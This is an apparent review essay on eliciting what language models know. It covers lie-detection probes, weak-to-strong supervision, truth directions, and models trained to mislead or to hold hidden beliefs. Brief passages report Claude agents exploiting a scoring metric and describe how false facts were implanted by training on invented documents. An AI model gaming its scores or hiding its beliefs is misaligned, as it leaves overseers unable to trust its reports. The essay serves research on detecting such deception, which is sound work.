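The researchers used 90 questions on 12 subjects and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts drawn from an uncensored model. They tested most methods on two models from the Qwen3 family. Three approaches increased truthful answers most reliably: giving the model plain text to continue without the usual chat format, showing it examples of truthful answers, and fine-tuning it to be honest about unrelated matters. The strongest methods also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. No method eliminated false answers.

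Detecting falsehoods was easier. When Casademunt and colleagues asked a censored model to judge its own responses, it did nearly as well as an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements had similar accuracy and needed less compute. These results are encouraging for the baseline strategy because honesty training and probes generalized to a subject the developers had trained the model to mislead people about.

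The researchers preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, which made success easier. Success in the plain-text format is also hard to interpret. The most effective prompt presented a transcript in which a "Chinese AI" evades the question and an "Unbiased AI" is about to answer. The model may be revealing what it knows, or it may be writing what such a character would say. Both would produce the same answer here, because an unbiased character would know the facts, as the researchers do.

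### Small models as supervisors

OpenAI's experiments replaced the human supervisor with a weak model. Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, also led this work. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, and treated its score as a ceiling on what the student could do. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

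gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered (72 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 60% of the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover 0% of the gap.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. Across 22 sets of language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the two models were close in size, but almost nothing when the supervisor was very small. Results were worst for reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of two chatbot responses people will prefer, and students usually recovered about 10%. Reward modelling is the task closest to how developers train assistants in practice,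 and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably scale poorly to models beyond human ability.

Adding a confidence loss improved results on the language tasks. This loss rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method assumes that the student is right more often than its supervisor when it strongly disagrees. It would also reinforce the student's confident mistakes, and it made results slightly worse for smaller students.

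Burns and colleagues present the set-up as a general way to study problems like ELK experimentally. They hope the weak labels need only indicate which task to perform, because the strong model has already learned how to perform it. But a student can outperform its supervisor for other reasons. In one experiment, they randomly flipped some correct labels, and students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels themselves, because random mistakes have no pattern to learn and so partly cancel out.

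Theorists have since proposed several explanations. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common ones: the student can represent more than its teacher, its training discourages complicated solutions more strongly, or training stops before it learns the teacher's errors. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses how weak labels might bring out knowledge from pretraining, but it assumes that the strong model already has that knowledge. A high score for gap recovered therefore does not prove that the labels elicited something the student already knew.

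The score also depends heavily on the choice of method and dataset. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported that in 2026 two researchers spent a week improving existing methods on small Qwen models and recovered 23% of the gap. A team of Claude agents then reached 97% in five more days. Anthropic also found that the agents exploited the scoring in ways it had not expected. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gains disappeared in production.

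### Whether the student copies its supervisor's errors

The most serious limitation that Burns and colleagues concede is that their students may be worse at imitating their supervisors than future models will be at imitating people. Pretraining prepares language models to imitate people, but not smaller language models. A student that predicts what its supervisor would say is equivalent to ARC's human simulator.

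The students copied some of their supervisors' errors. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, and when a student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy could rise early in training and then fall as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, but perhaps only because one model's errors are hard for another to predict.

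Burns and colleagues tested this by making the supervisor trivial to imitate. They added a sentence to every question stating the supervisor's answer, followed by "What do you think?" The average gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The test is extreme, since human supervisors don't usually write their answers into the question. But it shows that the main results depend on the supervisor being hard to imitate, and a language model may find human supervisors easy to imitate.

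Another limitation is that the strong models had probably seen many of the tasks, or similar ones, in text written by competent people. Superhuman knowledge would not appear in that text and might be harder to draw out. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise image models that had never seen a classification label. These models recovered about half the gap, so knowledge can be drawn out without labelled examples in pretraining, at least for images. But people could have labelled these images correctly, so the experiment did not test superhuman knowledge.

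### Labels that the model generates itself

If the danger lies in copying the supervisor, developers might do without the supervisor's labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which fine-tunes a model on labels that the model has produced itself. It searches for a set of labels D that makes this score as high as possible:

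U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D).

To calculate the sum, ICM hides one label yᵢ at a time and measures the probability the model assigns to it, given the example xᵢ and the other labels. The sum is high when the labels seem to follow one rule that the model can recognise. The penalty I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labelled correct, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without the penalty, the search could get a high score by giving every example the same label. ICM starts from about eight random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time.

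Wen and colleagues compared it with CCS and with training on external labels. Those labels were correct answers, except in the Alpaca dataset of chatbot responses, where they were individual people's judgments.

| Accuracy (%) | Checking maths solutions | TruthfulQA | Comparing chatbot responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 |
| ICM | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |
| Outside labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | 65.5 |

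An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with a version of ICM matched, on average, one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code.

ICM finds only concepts that are prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this by testing it on pairs of poems where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than chance. Farquhar and colleagues had objected to CCS because many features besides truth are logically consistent. Wen and colleagues argue that ICM addresses this objection by requiring labels to predict one another. But labels that reflect somebody else's opinions can also predict one another well.

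*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests how such distractions affect methods of this kind. It replaces ICM with a method that needs less compute and produces similarly accurate labels, and also tests CCS, PCA and probes trained on easy questions. When a character in the prompt endorsed one of two maths solutions at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. On statements by politicians and other public figures, nearly all the methods tracked political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even though the prompt asked about correctness.

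The methods also did poorly when dangerous examples were rare. When at least 99% of the computer commands in the training set were safe, no method that used the set scored above 0.75 AUROC at telling safe commands from malicious ones. A probe trained instead on easy questions about which number is larger reached 0.87 on the bigger of two models. Most methods were also about as confident about political value judgments as about maths. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training or any other method that fine-tunes the model, so their results don't directly refute those of Wen and colleagues. But the results do show that high scores on standard datasets are little evidence of how well a method works when truth is not the most prominent feature. Canavan and colleagues also warn that such a failure could go unnoticed where nobody has the right answers.

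### Questions that people could not answer

Almost all of these experiments use questions that people can answer, because, as EleutherAI's researchers explained, questions that human experts struggle with usually have no known correct answers to score a method against. The exception is a task where the correct answers are on record but people find them hard to judge from what they are shown.

Wen and colleagues used such a task, giving a model pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asking which was more likely to be the man's. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the answers were known. Five people judged 100 pairs and were right 60% of the time, while ICM reached about 80%, the same as training on correct labels. A method that found only what a human would say should have scored near 60%, so this is direct evidence against the human simulator in one case. Human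 labels used as examples in the prompt did not bring out the model's full ability, but they were only 53.8% accurate, so they gave the model little useful information.

The blog task still differs considerably from ARC's. The model makes a statistical guess from writing style and is wrong a fifth of the time, whereas the SmartVault's predictor has worked out what happened to a particular diamond. The blog task also gives the model no reason to prefer the human answer, because ICM is never given one.

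Mathematics could supply harder questions with reliable answers. A proof-checking program can confirm a result that no supervisor was able to judge, so researchers could record a method's verdict on a conjecture and score that verdict once a checked proof exists. None of the experiments by EleutherAI, OpenAI or Anthropic described here tests a method this way.

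## Is a truth direction the model's own belief?

A probe that separates true statements from false ones may have found a truth direction, a single direction in activation space along which the two differ. That direction could represent the model's own belief, but it could also represent what people commonly believe, or what the character the model is writing would say.

### Evidence for truth directions

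In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for truth directions in three sizes of Llama 2, a family of open models. They used simple, undisputed statements. Some datasets follow a template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "x is larger than y". Others negate such statements or join two of them with "and" or "or".

In the two larger models, true and false statements within a dataset formed visibly separate groups. Probes also transferred between datasets. Those trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

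In the model with 13 billion parameters, the directions separating true from false statements were opposite for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, while in the 70-billion model both kinds shared one direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that some directions represent a simpler feature than truth, such as how closely two words are associated. A close association between "Beijing" and "China" goes with truth in "Beijing is in China" but with falsehood in "Beijing is not in China". Training on statements together with their opposites should cancel out such a feature, and it did improve transfer.

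Another possibility is that the probes detect how probable a text is. For statements about cities, the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to the text correlated with truth at 0.85. For the negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the model predicts "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained other probes on non-factual text that ended in a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements were improbable, so the truth probes must detect something besides probability.

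The last experiment tested whether the models use these directions. Each prompt contained two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and a third for the model to label. Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations for a false third statement along a truth direction. Let d be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". They measured

effect = (d after the shift − d for false statements) / (d for true statements − d for false statements).

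An effect of 0 means the shift changed nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. The best direction in the 13-billion-parameter model ran from the average false statement to the average true one. It had an effect of 0.85 on false statements, and 0.97 when reversed and applied to true statements. A direction from logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified statements about as accurately. An accurate probe may therefore miss the direction the model uses most.

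However, all the statements in this test were about Spanish words, and their truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95. A direction learned from likely and unlikely text also had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. The transfer results are therefore better evidence than this test that the model represents truth in particular. Marks and Tegmark add that uncontroversial statements cannot be used to distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

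### What carries over to new tasks

Later results on transfer are mixed. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) reviews studies from 2025 and 2026. Some truth directions carried over to logically transformed statements and question answering, but others changed with the layer, the type of task, its complexity or the instructions. One of the studies places truth directions on a continuum, from those shared across many domains to those specific to one.

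Lu also tested which property carries over from one subject to another. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered questions about mathematics and films, then judged whether their own answers were correct. Lu focused on cases where a model confidently rejected a right answer or endorsed a wrong one. A direction running from the average wrong answer to the average right one should rank the rejected right answers above the endorsed wrong ones. When Lu applied directions from one subject to the other, they ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher in all eight comparisons.

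This counts against calling them truth directions, but it is partly good news for ELK, because a direct translator should report what the model thinks, including its mistakes. However, the experiment infers the model's judgement only from a yes-or-no reply, which might express the view of a character the model is playing.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found a similar pattern in conversations. Tran trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answers were correct and then kept the probe fixed. When a user repeated a question and Qwen2.5-7B stayed wrong, the probe's score rose on 79 of 80 questions. The score also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it. It seemed to follow whichever answer the model kept. Results from Llama-3-8B gave some support for this, but the pattern did not hold in four other models on questions outside the probe's training set.

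### The philosophers' objections

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two earlier kinds of probe on a 33-billion-parameter Llama model. Probes trained on labelled statements about subjects such as animals and cities were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", their accuracy was 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised this only to 53–60%. CCS scored 50–57% on pairs of statements and their negations, usually because it had learned which sentence contained the negation.

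Better data and larger models seem to solve part of this problem. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, probes trained with negations transferred to other negated statements, and in the larger models CCS transferred about as well as probes trained on labels. The choice of layer may matter too. Levinstein and Herrmann used layers near the end of the network, and a commenter on their forum post, *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*, recommended intermediate layers.

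Their conceptual objection is harder to answer with better data. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they know, and for those statements "true" largely coincides with "accepted by scientists" or "believed by most Westerners". Consistency needs no labels, but it can't single out truth either, as Farquhar and colleagues proved for CCS. Levinstein and Herrmann give another example. Let P(x) mean that people commonly believe x. A probe could give x the probability that it is true and commonly believed, and give its negation the probability that x is false or not commonly believed. These always add up to 1:

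Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x, or not P(x)) = 1.

Requiring probes' outputs to satisfy all the laws of probability would rule out some alternatives to truth but not others. For example, a probe that tracks what is true in a novel could still meet the requirement, because facts in a novel can follow the same logic as real ones.

Levinstein and Herrmann also point out that accurate information taken from a model need not be what the model believes. They imagine an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Someone who reverses every tip will make good forecasts, but the uncle does not believe those forecasts or use them when he buys shares. Similarly, a probe might build an accurate answer from information that the model uses quite differently.

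Language models may still have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that training a system only to predict words does not rule them out, because tracking the truth could be a means to that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helps them reproduce. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that whether language models also track the truth is largely an empirical question.

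### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for judging whether a model's internal representation counts as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and the more fully it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

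Accuracy means being right about things the model should have true beliefs about. The truth directions in the larger Llama models do well by this standard, but researchers can test this only on questions with settled answers.

A coherent representation gives compatible answers for a statement, its negation, its paraphrases and its combinations with other statements. Marks and Tegmark's datasets cover negation, "and" and "or", more than earlier work did. But in some layers, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities differed from the direction that separated their negations, and Herrmann and Levinstein count this as some evidence against coherence.

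They treat the same result as weak evidence against uniformity, the requirement that one way of reading the representation works across subjects. Later studies of transfer leave it uncertain whether models meet this requirement. A model that tracks truth differently in different subjects could still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would struggle to read its view on a new subject, which is what ELK needs them to do.

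The standard of use requires the model to rely on the representation as a belief when it decides what to output. This is close to ARC's criterion that knowledge should be what lowers the model's loss. Marks and Tegmark's interventions provide some evidence that the standard is met, but they changed only how a model labelled statements. In a broader test illustrated by Herrmann and Levinstein, researchers would shift the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and ask the model what to take out in the rain. If it then recommended a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that would be evidence of use.

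A direction could do well on all four standards and still represent someone else's beliefs. If a model usually writes as a well-informed expert, its representation of that expert's beliefs would be accurate, coherent and uniform, and the model would use it.

### A model of many speakers

The simulator view makes this worry more general. The pseudonymous writer janus distinguished the model, which simulates, from the characters that appear in its text. Murray Shanahan and colleagues likewise argued in 2023 that role-play explains a chatbot's behaviour better than human-like mental states do. The same model can continue an astronomer's lecture or a flat-earther's blog, and training rewards it for predicting both. It may represent what each speaker thinks about the shape of the Earth without having a belief of its own.

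This would be a different problem from the one in ARC's vault example, where the predictor has its own picture of the world. If a language model represents only its speakers' pictures of the world, a direct translator has no single picture to translate. The experiments in which probes followed "Alice" raised the same possibility, though a simpler cue could explain some of the results.

One reply is that a model of many speakers may still need a shared estimate of what is true because, as Burns argued, such an estimate helps predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) showed how this could produce a truth direction. They trained a very small model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later it learned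 to separate true statements from false ones along a direction, which improved its predictions of what came next. They also found a corresponding pattern in pretrained models. Prediction alone can therefore produce a truth direction, but text divided into truthful and untruthful is much simpler than text by many speakers who each hold a consistent set of opinions.

The other reply concerns chatbots. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* describes a model trained further with human feedback as a simulator of an agent, the helpful assistant. That agent might have a stable default view even if the underlying model has none. Eliciting that view would be useful, but it would achieve less than ARC wanted if the network's predictions relied on facts that never influenced the assistant's answers.

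### Whether a model believes the character it plays

If a model has beliefs of its own, separate from those of the characters it plays, its truth direction should change little when it takes on a role. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, using ten historical figures and five typical characters from past eras. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that light travels through an invisible "aether". They compared these with false statements that the character would have rejected, on similar topics.

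They induced the characters by prompting, by giving biographical examples, and by two kinds of fine-tuning. The lighter kind trained the model on 300 answers written in character. The deeper kind, Open Character Training, also taught the model the character's worldview and had it describe itself in character. For comparison, they included "emergent misalignment", in which narrow training, such as on bad medical advice, makes a model more generally harmful.

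A probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's data measured changes on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. The researchers also had the models assert the false claims and then challenged them with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Change in truth score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
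| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row involves different claims, and its truth score covers only falsehoods about historical atrocities and the people behind them.

After the lighter training, the model presented itself as the right character 98% of the time but rarely defended that character's false beliefs. This supports the idea that the model has a view separate from the role it plays. But that view was not fixed, since deeper training changed both the truth scores and the behaviour.

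With role-play, scores also fell less for false claims that the character believed than for other false claims. The difference was 0.86 with prompting and 0.93 with the lighter fine-tuning. These figures are on a separate, uncalibrated scale and cannot be compared with those in the table.

The probe is a weakness of the study because it never placed the characters' false beliefs clearly among the falsehoods. These beliefs scored 0.43 after the lighter training, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it. This may be because the probe partly measures how plausible a statement sounds. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief.

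### The assistant's default belief

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, object that in the role-play study the false statements came from the user, so it is unclear whether the model would have made them itself. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, which answered questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They define a "default belief" as what the assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, and checked this with five samples per question. A lie is then anything that contradicts the default belief, even if the character would believe it.

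Most of the eight earlier probes the researchers tested could distinguish the assistant's true answers from the characters' false ones. But the two kinds of answer came with different prompts, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the same character prompt, where the true answer was out of character.

They also tested whether probes confuse truth with following instructions. For example, one question asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, but the right answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. The table shows AUROC scores on Llama 3.3 70B for some of the probes (0.5 is chance).

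| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Instruction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
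| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The new probe learned from simple facts, their negations, and questions whose prompts required a wrong answer. Like Jayabahu's remedy, this separates the truth from the answer the model is supposed to give. The probe's perfect score on the instruction test is unsurprising, because its training data targeted that confusion. Its scores on the characters, which were at least 0.90 across all three models, are better evidence.

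The first row does not necessarily undermine the role-play study, which used a similar probe on the same model but at a late layer. Sturgeon and colleagues chose that layer after finding that their probe failed on chats at earlier ones. The stress test chose each probe's layer by its accuracy on the kind of data it was trained on, which usually led to a middle layer.

These results support the reply that a trained assistant has a default view which remains readable while it plays someone else. They do not show that the new probe reads belief rather than truth, because Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question the assistant got wrong, so its default belief always matched the correct answer. Their definition of default belief also relies on what the assistant says. If a model consistently concealed something, what it said instead would count as its default belief, and this is the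 case in which developers most need ELK.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) comes closer to that case with 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. The researchers verified these beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Probes had detected prompted lies better in more capable models, but they did much worse on these 13. A judge that read the reasoning still reached 82% balanced accuracy, partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that were visible in it. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

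### Beliefs that researchers implant

Another way to separate belief from truth is to give a model a false belief and check whether its truth direction then classifies that belief as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They tried persuasive prompts, direct edits to the model's parameters, and training on invented documents that treated the fact as true. Training worked best, using 40,000 of these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

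Researchers trained models on false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They judged the depth of a belief by whether the model applied it in related tasks, whether it kept the belief under challenge, and whether its activations resembled those for real knowledge. For the related tasks, they asked for smart-oven code and estimates of a bakery's maintenance costs. To challenge the belief, they told models that their training had included a falsehood, and had another model argue against them for four turns.

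Models trained on the documents usually passed these tests, except on the least plausible facts. For most facts, ordinary truth probes also classified the implanted claim as true and the original one as false. This suggests that the probes track what a model has learned to accept, even when what it accepts is false.

However, persuasive prompts also reversed the probes' outputs, and models given those prompts often abandoned the claim under pressure. A truth probe can therefore respond to what the current prompt asserts. In the role-play study, prompts had little effect on the truth scores, possibly because they described a character instead of arguing for a false fact.

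Even the models trained on documents were not always consistent. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on a smaller model, using 20 false and 20 true implanted facts and 20 facts the model had already learned. These probes picked out most of the implanted falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the falsehoods they picked out, because the probes partly measured how normal a text seemed, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages.
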